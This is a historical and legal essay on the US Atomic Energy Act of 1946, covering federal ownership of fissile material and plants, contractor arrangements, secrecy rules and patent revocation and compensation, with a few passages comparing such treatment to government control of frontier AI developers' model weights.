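# The Atomic Energy Act of 1946: federal ownership, born-secret information, and what the same treatment would mean for AI developers

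## How nuclear technology came under federal control in 1946

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* put nuclear technology in the United States under federal control. It created a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, which owned all the plutonium and enriched uranium in the country and nearly every plant able to make them. The act also barred patents in part of the field and made most nuclear information secret. President Harry Truman signed it on 1 August 1946. Historians often call it the McMahon Act, after the senator who introduced it. Congress rewrote it in 1954 to admit private industry under licence, and the 1954 version, as amended, is still in force.

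Governments often regulate firms and occasionally seize one. In 1946 Congress took over an entire technology, no matter who held any part of it, including parts that nobody had yet made. Absorption here means this kind of takeover. Companies already had contracts, inventors had patents, and scientists and an allied government had understandings with Washington. Congress had to either address each of these arrangements in the Act or ignore it.

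### Physicists censor themselves

In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, split the uranium nucleus by bombarding it with neutrons. By the following March physicists had evidence that each split released two or three neutrons, which might split other nuclei. Such a chain reaction could in principle power an electrical plant or a bomb.

Physicists were the first to try to keep fission research secret. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a history of the American secrecy rules, traces the effort to Leo Szilard, a Hungarian émigré at Columbia University. From February 1939 he pressed American, British and French colleagues to hold back their papers on fission. The attempt failed that year, partly because he could not reach an agreement with the leading French group and partly because the Americans disagreed among themselves. The government had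 little interest in secrecy. In April 1940 an admiral sitting in on the official uranium committee suggested that the scientists impose whatever censorship they thought necessary, since the government would impose none.

So the physicists restricted publication themselves. By June 1940 Gregory Breit, a physicist and member of the National Academy of Sciences, was running a committee that read papers on fission before the journals printed them. Sensitive papers went to a small group of researchers, and the journals were to publish them eventually under their original dates so that the authors would keep credit for their discoveries. No statute backed this arrangement, so physicists who withheld their papers had only a promise in return.

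The censorship may have mattered a good deal. One paper that its authors withheld that year reported measurements on carbon showing that graphite would work well as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong and turned to heavy water, of which they never had enough. But the censorship was incomplete. *Physical Review* published a Berkeley report on the new element neptunium that gave readers a clue to plutonium, and the British embassy protested.

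### A secret industry under contract

Formal secrecy began in the summer of 1940 with a new federal research committee under Vannevar Bush, president of the Carnegie Institution. Its chief investigators signed secrecy pledges, and it adopted compartmentalization, the rule that each person learns only what their task requires. The Army took over responsibility for building the bomb in June 1942. Its Corps of Engineers set up the Manhattan Engineer District that August, and in September General Leslie Groves took command of what became known as the Manhattan Project.

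The Army contracted most of this work out to firms and universities. The chemical company DuPont, for example, agreed in October 1942 to build a plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, for separating plutonium from irradiated uranium. At its peak the project employed about 130,000 people, and Gosling (2010), in *The Manhattan Project*, the Energy Department's official history, compares its plant and labour force to those of the American car industry. According to *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, this was the first time that secrecy rules bound many employees of private corporations, colleges and universities as well as soldiers and civil servants.

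By August 1945, the United States government already had a monopoly on nuclear technology in practice. The monopoly rested on contracts and wartime authority, and no statute settled who would own the technology in peacetime.

### Two bills

The first proposal came from the people who had run the Manhattan Project. In the summer of 1945, two War Department lawyers drafted a bill for a committee that the Secretary of War had appointed. It proposed a nine-member commission with a strong military presence and powers much like those of the Manhattan Project. On 3 October, Truman urged Congress to pass the bill, known there as the May-Johnson bill, quickly. Groves and Bush testified that only government control could prevent the misuse of atomic power. Some eminent physicists, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, thought the bill acceptable.

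Many of their colleagues in Chicago and at Oak Ridge opposed the bill. They had put up with military control of research during the war and saw no reason to continue it. The penalties for security breaches, ten years in prison and a fine, also alarmed them. Gosling puts the fine at $100,000, while Garisto's article for the American Physical Society, *December 1945*, puts it at $10,000. According to the Nuclear Museum, the Chicago scientists enlisted a law professor, Edward Levi, who objected that such a bill amounted to the government judging how research is best done. The scientists organised in Washington, Senator Arthur Vandenberg held the bill up in the Senate, and Truman withdrew his support.

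Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut introduced the substitute bill on 20 December 1945. It put civilians in charge and tried to leave basic science free while restricting the related technical information. Groves opposed it. He wanted tighter security, a larger military role, and continued military custody of the weapons. He also thought part-time posts would attract more eminent commissioners.

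McMahon largely won on civilian control. The House voted for a version with one military member on the commission, but gave way when the Senate's negotiators held out for an all-civilian body, as Time reported that summer. The final text went much further on secrecy than his draft, for two reasons. First, nobody could say where basic science ended and technique began; a witness told the senators that the two ran together in "indescribable confusion". Second, news of a Soviet espionage ring in Canada broke in early 1946, while the Senate committee was still working on the bill. In *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, a review of the historian Alex Wellerstein's book on nuclear secrecy, Wilson (2021) reports that Groves himself leaked the story, and that without the leak the legal category of secret nuclear data might never have existed. The timing was certainly convenient for Groves, but the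 second claim is speculative, and Congress also had its own doubts about whether the Espionage Act of 1917 was strong enough.

The act set harsher penalties than the ten years in prison that the scientists had objected to. Under section 10, anyone who disclosed the secret data with intent to injure the United States faced up to twenty years in prison or, if the jury recommended it, life imprisonment or death.

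The dispute over the two bills was mostly about whether the military or civilians should control nuclear technology. Both bills put the federal government in charge, and Gosling describes the result as the transfer of an existing government monopoly from one agency to another.

### The Commission and its overseers

The President appointed the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission with the Senate's consent, and they could hold no other job. A general manager ran the organisation day to day and oversaw divisions for research, production, engineering and military application. Only the director of military application had to be an officer of the armed forces. A General Advisory Committee of nine civilians gave scientific advice. The Army and Navy kept some influence through a Military Liaison Committee, which could take a disagreement to the service secretaries and through them to the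 President.

The Commission combined an unusual number of roles. It owned the materials and the plants, paid for research, built bombs at the President's direction, issued licences, set safety standards and decided which information the public could see. When it took somebody's property, it also made the first decision on the price. Congress split up some of these roles when it abolished the Commission in 1974. According to the National Archives, supporters and critics of nuclear power had by then come to agree that one agency should not both promote the industry and regulate it. A separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission began work in January 1975.

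Congress oversaw the Commission through a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, made up of nine senators and nine representatives, with no more than five from one party in each group. The Commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and every bill on atomic energy in either chamber went to it. Most members of Congress could not see the facts about atomic energy, so democratic control of the field depended mainly on these eighteen legislators.

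The handover took five months. The Commission first met on 13 November 1946, and the Army kept running the plants until the end of the year so that work would not stop. On 31 December Truman issued *Executive Order 9816* (1946), which transferred the project to the Commission at midnight. In its first report to Congress, the Atomic Energy Commission (1947) counted more than 5,000 direct employees of the Manhattan District at the transfer and more than 50,000 people working for its contractors. About ten in eleven of the people running the nation's nuclear plants therefore worked for contractors rather than the government. Section 9 of the Act accordingly listed contracts, agreements and leases among the federal interests to be transferred, along with the bombs and the uranium. From 1 January 1947, companies with wartime contracts did the same work for the Commission instead of the Army.

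### Free competition as a goal

In Section 1 of the Act, Congress declared that the development of atomic energy should, so far as practicable, serve several public goals, including "strengthening free competition in private enterprise". Section 4 nevertheless made it a crime for a private person to own a plant for producing fissionable material, except for research facilities too small to produce enough for a bomb within a reasonable time.

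The declaration had some substance, though it made every goal subject to the "paramount objective" of common defence and security. Competition had to give way where the two conflicted. Congress expected competition to begin later, among firms that used atomic energy. Under section 7, the Commission was to report on each civilian use once it became practical. Congress would then have ninety days of session to consider the report, after which the Commission could grant licences. These had to be non-exclusive, and the Commission had to refuse or attach conditions to any licence where the licensee's activities might foster a monopoly.

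But section 7 also barred licences for any activity, other than research, that produced fissionable material as a by-product. An ordinary uranium reactor does this because some of its uranium turns into plutonium as it runs. Private firms could therefore hope to compete in using isotopes or building instruments, but hardly at all in generating power, which interested them most. Congress had said that any law in so uncertain a field would need revision, and it revised this one in 1954.

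### Property, patents and promises

The Act brought nuclear materials, inventions and information under federal control. The government took ownership of fissionable material, which included plutonium, enriched uranium and anything else the Commission found able to sustain a chain reaction. It also controlled dealings in source material, meaning uranium, thorium and their ores. The Act revoked some patents and limited others, and it placed most of the information in a new legal category called Restricted Data.

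People already had arrangements for each of these before August 1946, and the Act had no general clause saying what became of them, so each case has to be examined separately. Uranium on public land became the government's, subject to valid existing claims. People whom the Army had allowed to see secret data could keep seeing it while the FBI investigated them afresh. In other cases the Act offered money, and in some it offered nothing.

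The Fifth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution lets the government take private property for public use only if it pays just compensation, meaning a fair price. Under Section 13 of the Act, the Commission set the sum, and an owner who found it too low received half of it and could sue for the rest of what he thought he was owed. Suppose the Commission valued a stock of ore at $100,000 and the owner thought it worth $160,000. He could accept the $100,000, or he could take $50,000 and sue for another $110,000. If the court agreed with him, he would end up with $60,000 more than the Commission had offered. But he would have only half the offered sum while he waited, and the court might value the ore below the offer, so an owner short of cash had good reason to accept the Commission's price.

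A patent is also property. For a limited number of years, it lets an inventor stop others from making, using or selling an invention. In exchange, the inventor publishes a description of how the invention works. That exchange is hard to maintain in a field where publishing may be a crime.

An owner has a right to a thing against everybody, while someone who was promised it has a right only against whoever made the promise. Suppose a mining company has ten tons of uranium ore and has promised two of them to a university for next spring. If the Commission requisitions all ten tons, section 13 entitles the company to payment for its lost property. The university has lost a delivery, and it can complain to the company, which no longer has the ore. Because section 13 covers "property or interests therein", the university's lawyers might argue that its contract was an interest in the ore, but their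 case is plainly weaker than the company's. The scientists whose papers Breit had held back would have had no property to claim payment for, only an assurance that their papers would one day appear under the right date.

The same distinction matters for artificial intelligence. A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its most valuable possession is usually the model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up a model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model. A company can own weights, and a government might take them. Developers may also make promises whose stated beneficiary is a model, such as to preserve its weights or reward it for honesty. These promises concern things the developer controls, so if the government takes the weights, the company may no longer be able to keep its promises.

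## Government ownership of fissionable material and the plants that made it

What a company or university lost under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 depended on whether it held a plant, nuclear material, a mining claim or a contract.

### Plants

Section 4 covers production, which Congress defined broadly. To "produce" fissionable material means to manufacture or refine it, separate it from other substances, or create more of it. The definition covers the plants at Oak Ridge, which separated the scarce isotope uranium-235 from ordinary uranium, and the reactors at Hanford in Washington State, which turned uranium into plutonium. It excludes the processing of ordinary uranium, such as DuPont's wartime work turning uranium ore into metal at its plant in Deepwater, New Jersey.

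Anyone who wilfully owned a production plant, or produced fissionable material without authority, faced up to five years in prison and a $10,000 fine. A company needed a licence to manufacture, transfer or acquire a plant, so it could not avoid the ban by building plants for somebody else. Congress also counted any important component specially designed for a plant as a plant in itself.

The Atomic Energy Commission judged which research facilities were small enough to be exempt from the ban. The Radiation Laboratory of the University of California at Berkeley is a likely example. The *Initial Report of the Commission* (1947) notes that the government owned only certain buildings and equipment there.

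Congress called the Commission the "exclusive owner" of every plant outside this exception. But section 4 does not provide for paying a plant's previous owner, and it lacks the explicit transfer of title that Congress wrote for fissionable material. Section 5 let the Commission buy or condemn a private plant and pay just compensation. Congress may not have thought hard about how the two sections fit together, because no company owned a plant that could make material for a bomb.

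### Plutonium, enriched uranium and ore

The Act itself gave the Commission title to all fissionable material "now or hereafter produced". If a university had used private money to make a speck of plutonium in 1948, the plutonium would have belonged to the Commission as soon as it existed. The university could have claimed payment and, if the Commission agreed, kept the plutonium in its laboratory, but it could not have sold it.

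The Act gave people who already had fissionable material sixty days before possessing it without the Commission's authority became a crime. After that, nobody could import or export it. Producing it outside the United States, directly or indirectly, was also banned, so an American company could not move production to Canada.

The Commission could also add materials to the fissionable category. Uranium-233, which a reactor can make from thorium, was first named in the 1954 Act, but under the 1946 Act the Commission could already determine that such a material was fissionable. Any private owner would then lose title to it and gain a right to payment, so a company working on a new nuclear material could not be sure of keeping it.

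The Commission owned all the material, so it was the only source for researchers. Congress directed it to distribute enough for "widespread independent research", with or without charge, but never enough for anyone to build a bomb. The Commission had to recall material from users who broke its safety rules or used the material for a purpose they had not disclosed in their application.

Congress regulated uranium and thorium ore less strictly. A mine owner kept title to the ore and needed no licence while it was still in the ground. Once he had mined it, he needed a licence to sell, deliver or export it, unless the quantity was too small to matter. The Commission could guarantee prices to encourage mining, and could also requisition ore if it paid for it. Its officials could inspect a deposit without the owner's consent but needed consent for exploratory operations. Congress barred the Commission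 from demanding reports on quantities of ore where reporting would discourage independent prospectors.

These controls took time to set up. At the end of January 1947, the Commission was still considering a plan for source materials, while another federal office continued the wartime controls on uranium.

### Licences to use atomic energy

Under section 7, a company needed a licence to make equipment that ran on atomic energy or to use atomic energy, except in research and medical therapy. Before the first licence for any new civilian use was issued, Congress had to receive a report on the likely social, political, economic and international effects.

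A licence would have given a company only a weak right. It ran for a fixed period, and the Commission could revoke it at any time under its own procedures. The company also had to agree to give the Commission whatever technical information about its work the Commission thought necessary to encourage similar activities by as many licensees as possible. A firm that had spent years developing a use could therefore end up helping its competitors.

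The ban on licensing reactors that made plutonium did not apply to the Commission. If its production plants gave off usable energy, it could sell that energy to public or private utilities under contracts that provided for reasonable resale prices. A utility could therefore buy nuclear power from the government but could not generate it in an ordinary reactor of its own.

### Mining claims on public land

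In the American West, prospectors could stake mining claims on federal land. In section 5(b)(7), Congress reserved the uranium and thorium in that land but exempted valid existing claims. This exemption is the clearest protection of an existing private right in sections 4, 5, 7 and 9.

The amount a prospector could recover for his uranium depended partly on when he staked his claim. Suppose two prospectors each mined uranium worth $50,000, of which $20,000 was its value in the ground and $30,000 reflected the work of finding and extracting it. The first had a valid claim from July 1946, so he owned his uranium and could seek the full $50,000 if the Commission requisitioned it. The second staked his claim that September, so his uranium belonged to the Commission. It could demand delivery and pay what it considered fair for the work, including a profit, but nothing for the value in the ground,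 so he might get about $30,000. If the Commission did not want the uranium, the reservation lapsed and he could keep it.

Unlike other prospectors, people and companies that had taken part in the bomb project could not profit from claims they staked after the Act on land they knew, from confidential official information, to contain uranium. Congress was evidently worried that insiders would use the government's secrets to acquire property that the government would then have to buy back.

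### Contracts that continued on new terms

Most companies in the nuclear industry held contracts rather than mines or plants. Section 9 dealt only with the government's side of these contracts. It transferred that side to the Commission, along with the government's nuclear patents and patent applications, so the Commission now owed the companies the money due under their contracts.

Truman went somewhat further in *Executive Order 9816*. He transferred all property of the Manhattan Engineer District to the Commission, whether or not it related to atomic energy, unless the Secretary of War asked to keep a particular item and the Commission agreed. If they disagreed, the President decided. He also gave the Commission the War Department's wartime powers over the contracts it inherited. Other agencies that had lent services to the Manhattan Project had to keep providing them until someone gave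 thirty days' notice.

The Commission received $501 million of the War Department's nuclear funds and immediately committed $263,991,000 of it, more than half, to contracts and other debts that came with the project.

Section 4(c)(2) authorized the Commission to "make, or to continue in effect" contracts for producing fissionable material in its plants, to the extent it thought necessary. It could keep an existing contract but did not have to. New production contracts had to forbid subcontracting without the Commission's approval, and the contractor had to submit reports, accept frequent inspections and obey the Commission's safety and security rules.

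Under section 10(b)(5), no production contract could be made or continued unless the contractor agreed in writing to keep people away from Restricted Data until they had clearance. The FBI had to investigate each person's "character, associations, and loyalty", and the Commission then had to decide that giving them access would not endanger national security. The FBI received $5 million of the project's funds.

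The clearance rule changed the terms of existing contracts without the contractors' consent. A company could refuse the new promise, but then its contract could not continue. The Act did not specify what such a company would be owed, so that would have depended on the termination terms in its contract and on general law. An employee could also lose his job because of the rule. Someone who had worked on the project throughout the war could lose access because an official distrusted his friends, even if his employer was satisfied with him.

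Federal control also extended to agreements between private parties. After the war, workers at Carbide & Carbon Chemicals, the Union Carbide subsidiary at Oak Ridge, chose a union from the Congress of Industrial Organizations to represent them. The union and the company negotiated a labour contract and submitted it to the Manhattan District for approval. The Commission inherited the decision, took advice from outside labour experts and approved the contract, but reserved the clauses on security and continuity of work for further consideration.

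Local governments also lost tax revenue, because the Commission's property was exempt from state and local taxes, including land that had once been taxed. Congress let the Commission make payments in place of this revenue, at its discretion. The payments generally could not exceed the taxes that would have been due on the property in the condition in which the Commission had acquired it. A county whose farmland had become a reactor site could therefore receive roughly what the farms would have paid, or more if the project had placed special burdens on the county.

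### Oak Ridge, Hanford and Los Alamos

The Commission's first report listed eight principal installations, some still under construction. Carbide ran the gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, which separated uranium-235 by forcing uranium gas through porous barriers. General Electric ran Hanford, a reservation of nearly 400,000 acres, and the University of California ran the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico. Carbide kept operating its plant through the transfer, with a new federal customer. General Electric and the University of California handled the change differently.

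General Electric had only recently arrived at Hanford. DuPont had built and run the plant during the war, but its contract let it leave nine months after the fighting ended. According to *Supplying the Nuclear Arsenal*, a history of the American production reactors, Groves and the Secretary of War both begged the company to stay. DuPont delayed its departure because the new Commission was slow to form, but still refused to stay permanently.

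Groves turned to General Electric, which hesitated, partly because Congress was still debating the bill. On 28 May 1946 the company's president, Charles Wilson, accepted on conditions. General Electric wanted the government to cover all its costs and protect it from liability for hazards of "an unusual and unpredictable nature". It also wanted a clause freeing it from its obligations if the coming atomic energy law imposed terms it found unacceptable, with the company as sole judge. The government also agreed to pay for a laboratory where General Electric would develop nuclear power, which became the Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory at Schenectady, New York.

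General Electric thus negotiated its own protection against absorption two months before the Act became law. It could leave without having to argue that the new law had broken its contract. General Electric still took over the plant when DuPont formally withdrew at the start of September, a month after the Act became law. The War Department extended the company's interim contract twice, until 30 January 1947, so that the new commissioners could study the terms. In 1951 the Commission renewed the arrangement to June 1956 (*Plutonium Production*, Physics Today, 1951), and General Electric stayed at Hanford in some capacity until 1968.

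A company could bargain like this because the Commission owned the Hanford plant but could not have run it for long without a company and its engineers. The three reactors there were wearing out. Their graphite cores had swollen and were bending the tubes that carried fuel and cooling water, and the Army had shut one reactor down in March 1946 to save it for later. The bombs of the time needed polonium, which the reactors made and which loses half its strength in 138 days, so the existing bombs would have become useless if all the reactors had stopped for a year or more.

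Ownership also did not give the Commission close control of the plants. Early in 1947 its production director complained that General Electric was building houses and waste tanks before the production facilities that the Commission wanted. The company replied that replacement reactors would need great quantities of steel and cement, which industry was no longer under wartime pressure to supply. The wartime supplier of pure graphite had closed its operation.

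The University of California ran Los Alamos for much longer than its leaders seem to have wanted. In 1946 its president, Robert Gordon Sproul, said he would be very happy to get rid of bomb making, plutonium and New Mexico, but the university stayed on under contract W-7405-ENG-36. Truslow and Smith's *Manhattan District History* (1961), an account of the laboratory written in 1946 and 1947, carries that number on its cover and names the Commission as the other party. The University of California Regents' *Approval of Contracts for Operation of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (1997) shows that the university's governing board was still extending a contract with the same number that year.

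By then the Commission had been gone for more than twenty years, and the university's contract was with the Department of Energy. Even with the technology under federal ownership, the university had run the laboratory since 1943 without having to compete for the work. The department first opened the contract to other bidders in 2005, after financial and security lapses, according to the Los Angeles Times in *UC Moves Toward Bid to Keep Role at Los Alamos*.

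### Whether the Act expropriated an industry

Very little fissionable material or plant property was in private hands when the Act passed, so the government had little to take, although the Act read on its own looks like one of the largest expropriations in American history.

DuPont is the clearest example. The government paid about $350 million for Hanford, and DuPont's fee for building it was one dollar, as Time reported in *How to Make a Buck*. DuPont did not receive the dollar until 1950 because the government took so long to wind up the contract. That year the company agreed to build a plant for the hydrogen bomb programme for another dollar, again with the government paying all the costs. Neither DuPont nor General Electric lost an investment when the Commission became Hanford's owner.

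The same was true of the other large plants, which the government had paid for and owned before the Act. Bomb-scale production had existed in the United States only inside the Manhattan Project. The Commission's list of installations alone would not rule out private plants, because it appears under the heading "Government-owned facilities". The private owners most exposed to the Act were miners, whom Congress allowed to keep their ore under licence, and inventors, whose patents are a separate matter.

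Companies did lose an opportunity. General Electric had told the government that it cared about peaceful as well as military uses of atomic energy, and in 1945 it could reasonably have hoped to own a nuclear power plant one day. After August 1946 it could study nuclear power in a government-funded laboratory, but it could not own an ordinary power reactor or its fuel. This may have been a serious commercial loss, but it is much harder to claim compensation for a lost hope of entering a future industry than for a lost factory.

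The charge of expropriation is therefore weak for the industry that existed in 1946, though it is stronger for the one that might have grown up afterwards. Congress acted while the government was still the main investor and almost the only customer. If it had waited until private companies had built their own reactors, the same law would have taken a great deal of their property. Frontier AI developers have built their models largely with private money, so applying these ownership clauses to them would look much more like expropriation.

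### Private reactors in 1954, private fuel in 1964

The monopoly became awkward as nuclear power grew more practical. By the early 1950s, General Electric, Union Carbide, DuPont and Westinghouse were running plants or laboratories for the Commission, and their engineers knew the technology well, but none of the companies could own a power reactor. In 1953 the Commission itself proposed legislation to let others own and operate nuclear power plants and lease or buy fissionable material.

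The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* created commercial licences for private reactors but kept fissionable material in public ownership. It defined a "utilization facility", such as a power reactor, separately from a production facility, so a company could get a licence for a power reactor even though the reactor made some plutonium as it ran. The Act renamed fissionable material "special nuclear material" and declared that federal title to all such material in the country was "essential to the common defense and security".

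According to *What It Proposes*, Time's account of the bill, companies would acquire their own reactors while the government kept title to the nuclear materials. A utility could therefore own the building, the reactor vessel and the turbines but not the uranium inside. If the reactor turned some of that uranium into plutonium, the government owned the plutonium too, and the utility received payment for producing it.

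*AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age*, a 2025 commentary by Emily de La Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic in The National Interest, treats the 1954 Act as a model for artificial intelligence. It credits the Act with allowing private companies to commercialise nuclear technology under a single federal regulator. That is a fair account of how Congress treated reactors, but it fits fuel less well, since Congress required public ownership of fuel for another ten years.

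Congress ended mandatory government ownership of fissionable material in August 1964, when it passed the Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act. The act let licensed companies own the enriched uranium in their reactors and the plutonium that the reactors made. The government still decided who could hold these materials and on what conditions, but it no longer had to own them. Its monopoly on owning reactor fuel had lasted eighteen years, ten years longer than its monopoly on owning power reactors.

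## Revoked patents and what their owners were paid

Some inventors already held patents on nuclear processes in August 1946. These patents were among the few pieces of private nuclear property that Congress took. A patent must describe an invention in enough detail for a skilled person to copy it, so a published patent on a better way of making plutonium would have shown foreign governments how to do it.

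During the war, the Patent Office had held such patents back under a 1917 law that Congress broadened in 1940. In *Patents and Atomic Energy*, Newman and Miller, two lawyers who had helped draft the 1946 Act, doubted that this power covered applications filed after the war. In any case, it only delayed publication. Some of the Act's opponents had suggested permanently secret patents, which would be hard to enforce because competitors could not read them. Newman and Miller rejected the idea because of the confusion that lawsuits over such patents would cause.

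### What section 11 did to a patent

In section 11 of the Act, the U.S. Congress banned new patents on inventions useful solely for producing fissionable material, or for using fissionable material or atomic energy in a weapon. It also revoked existing patents on such inventions and promised the patent owners just compensation.

If an invention also had other uses, Congress revoked its patent only to the extent that somebody used the invention for fissionable material or weapons. Newman and Miller give the example of a high-vacuum pump that helped to separate uranium isotopes but also had ordinary industrial uses. Its patent holder could still stop a rival from selling copies to other industries, but not stop the Commission from licensing another manufacturer to make the pump for Oak Ridge. The invention did not have to be specially designed for nuclear work, or even important to it, so a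 patented stepladder would lose some of its protection if workers at Hanford used it to keep the plant running.

Congress freed nuclear research from patents in a similar way. A university could build its own copy of a patented cyclotron, a machine that accelerates particles, and use it in atomic research without paying the patent holder. Newman and Miller read the clause as not allowing the university to buy the copy from a rival manufacturer. On that reading, the patent holder kept most of his market, since few laboratories would build what they could buy. But the clause also covered development, so a large industrial laboratory working on nuclear power could build its own equipment without regard to patents.

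Patents on civilian uses of atomic energy survived, but their owners could lose the power to refuse a licence. The Commission had to declare a patent "affected with the public interest" if the invention used atomic energy or was essential to using it, and if licensing it was necessary to the Act's purposes. The Commission and any company licensed under section 7 could then use the invention. The owner received a reasonable royalty, which the Commission set if the two sides could not agree, and no court could order the licensee to stop. An inventor who patented a valve that every ship's reactor needed could therefore collect royalties, but could not use the patent to dominate the business of building such reactors. Britain had allowed compulsory licences since 1883, while American patent owners had defeated similar proposals for half a century.

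The drafters exempted medical therapy from licensing under section 7, but only section 7 licensees could use the compulsory patent licence. The inventor of an atomic device for treating cancer could therefore charge whatever people would pay, which Newman and Miller admitted was a drafting mistake. The Commission could still take the patent, because Congress had let it buy or condemn any patent, patent application or invention in the field, with just compensation. The Patent Office had to notify the Commission of every relevant application.

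Inventors whose work was useful for fissionable material or weapons also had to report it to the Commission, unless they described it in a patent application. They had sixty days from the Act's passage, the invention's completion, or the moment they first had reason to believe it was useful for either purpose, whichever came last. For most existing inventions that meant 30 September 1946. Newman and Miller expected some inventors to evade the rule by pretending their work was unfinished, and thought prompt and fair payment was the best way to win inventors' cooperation.

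The date of an invention affected its owner's position as much as its use did:

| Use of the invention | Patent granted before the Act | Patent sought or granted afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Solely fissionable material or weapons | Lost entirely; just compensation due | No patent; the Commission could grant an award |
| Fissionable material or weapons, among other uses | Lost for those uses; just compensation due | Valid only for other uses; the Commission could grant an award |
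| Nuclear research | Lost for research use; just compensation due | Valid only for other uses; no payment for research use |
| Civilian atomic energy | Kept, subject to compulsory licences with royalties | The same |

Congress did not guarantee adequate payment for every future nuclear invention, although Newman and Miller wrote that none would "fail of adequate reward". The owner of an existing patent had a right to payment, but an inventor who was too late to get a patent could only apply for an award, which the Commission "may grant". The same was true of an inventor whose application was still pending when the Act passed, however early he had made his discovery.

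### The House defends patents

An eleven-member Senate committee drafted the patent clauses, and the Senate passed them unanimously. The House then replaced them with clauses written by the ranking majority member of its Patents Committee, which protected patent rights but did not provide for secrecy. Under the House clauses, the Patent Office could have published Restricted Data, even though, as Newman and Miller pointed out, the same House had voted for the death penalty for disclosing it without authorization.

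*For Slow Neutrons, Slow Pay* (Turchetti, 2006) lists the American Bar Association, the Association of Manufacturers and the National Patent Council among the proposal's many critics. The chairman of the House Patents Committee called the proposal "the end of the patent system". A former assistant patent commissioner told another House committee that its drafters had copied it from the constitution of the Soviet Union. That claim about the clauses' origin was absurd, but in 1948 two of the drafters, Newman and Miller, themselves called the Act a "socialist island" in a privately controlled economy.

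The Manhattan Project's patent practice may have encouraged the House to think that ordinary patents and secrecy could coexist. Captain Robert Lavender, the chief patent adviser in Vannevar Bush's wartime research office, told the senators that the government had filed patent applications on every detail of the work, including the bomb. When McMahon asked why anybody needed to patent an atomic bomb, Lavender explained that outsiders would file their own applications once the bomb had gone off, and that whoever filed first had an advantage in a dispute. The government's applications were in separate safes at the Patent Office.

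In the end the House gave way, and the Senate's clauses became law.

### How the Commission set the price

Owners applied for payment to a Patent Compensation Board made up of two or more Commission employees. The Commission had the final say over the Board's decisions, though owners could go to court.

The Board had to consider any defence that an infringer could have raised in court, such as that the invention was not new. It also had to consider how far federal research money had paid for the invention, how useful, novel and important it was, and, except when setting royalties, how much people actually used it. It could consider what the owner had spent on the invention, but did not have to, since an inventor can spend a great deal on something of little value.

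Newman and Miller thought the main factor in compensation should be the royalties the owner could have earned if Congress had not revoked his patent. But nobody could observe a market royalty for a device that only the government could lawfully use. The two lawyers conceded that estimating profits on untried devices in an unknown field would be hard even for "a corps of clairvoyants".

Secrecy made this worse for claimants, who had to show that the government used their inventions when the details of that use were usually secret. According to Turchetti, Bennett Boskey, a lawyer in the Commission's general counsel's office, acknowledged in 1950 that an applicant was to a considerable extent "working in the dark". Applicants could not cross-examine witnesses about the methods in use, because the answers would have been secret.

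Newman and Miller argued that an inventor who could not patent a weapons device lost almost nothing. The government was the only lawful user of such a device, and an older law already let it use any patented invention without the owner's consent. The argument is sound for the right to exclude others, because the inventor had nobody to exclude. It is weaker on payment, because under the older law a patent owner could have the Court of Claims set the royalty the government owed him, while an inventor without a patent now depended on the Commission's discretion.

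The two groups also had different remedies. Someone who disputed a royalty or a discretionary award could appeal only to the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia, within thirty days. That court had to accept the Commission's findings of fact if substantial evidence supported them. Under section 13, the owner of a revoked patent could instead take half the Commission's figure and sue for the rest.

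If the Commission valued a revoked patent at $200,000 and the owner refused, he received $100,000 at once. A court that valued the patent at $500,000 would then add $400,000. A court that valued it at $150,000 would add only $50,000, leaving him $50,000 worse off than if he had accepted. If he thought that these were the only two possible verdicts, the suit was a good bet once he put the chance of the higher one above one in seven:

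150,000 + 350,000 × p > 200,000, so p > 1/7

That leaves out legal fees and losses from waiting, both of which could be large for a secret invention. Section 13 did not require the owner to return anything if the court's figure was less than the half he had already received.

### Fermi's slow neutrons

In October 1934 Enrico Fermi and his group at the University of Rome put a block of paraffin between a source of neutrons and the elements they were bombarding. The elements became far more radioactive because hydrogen in the paraffin had slowed the neutrons, which made them more likely to react with nuclei. The group applied for an Italian patent within days and for an American one in October 1935. Gabriello Giannini, a former student of Fermi's with an office in New York, looked for buyers in return for an equal share of the American and Canadian royalties.

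The United States issued the patent on 2 July 1940. According to *Enrico Fermi*, the Energy Department's list of his patents, it covered producing radioactive isotopes with neutrons slowed by materials including hydrogen and carbon. The Patent Office refused a second application, for sixty new isotopes, because Fermi had already published the results. In December 1942 he used graphite, a form of carbon, to slow the neutrons in the first working reactor, and the plutonium reactors at Hanford also used graphite.

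Scientists on the bomb project had to hand over their new inventions. According to Turchetti, eighteen of the five hundred patents produced at Los Alamos were based on Fermi's inventions, and the government took these for a symbolic dollar each. Officials promised to pay later for patents that predated the project. Leo Szilard settled earlier, agreeing in 1943 to assign certain inventions made before November 1940 for $15,417.60, according to the Commission's later correspondence with him.

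Fermi and his colleague Emilio Segrè had a harder problem, because their business partner, Giannini, was outside the project. Their agreement obliged them to tell him about new uses of the patent, but the Espionage Act forbade them to tell him about this one. They asked the government's attorneys for written instructions and sent Giannini a letter that the patent officers had seen. In it they claimed only that they were now in a better position to negotiate. Giannini learned the reason when the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

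In October 1945 Giannini wrote to Bush, who promised compensation and, in Turchetti's account, agreed on about $900,000. Evidently no contract followed, because the two sides were still negotiating in June 1946, when the inventors' lawyer offered to sell for at least $450,000. Lavender replied, "Well, now we have something definite to go on." Seven weeks later the McMahon Act became law, and the decision passed to the Atomic Energy Commission, which had not yet been formed.

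The Commission did not issue rules for patent claims until June 1948. That October Giannini's company asked for $1 million in compensation and $100,000 a year until the patent expired in 1957, or $1.9 million in all. The inventors' lawyer indicated that they would still take $900,000.

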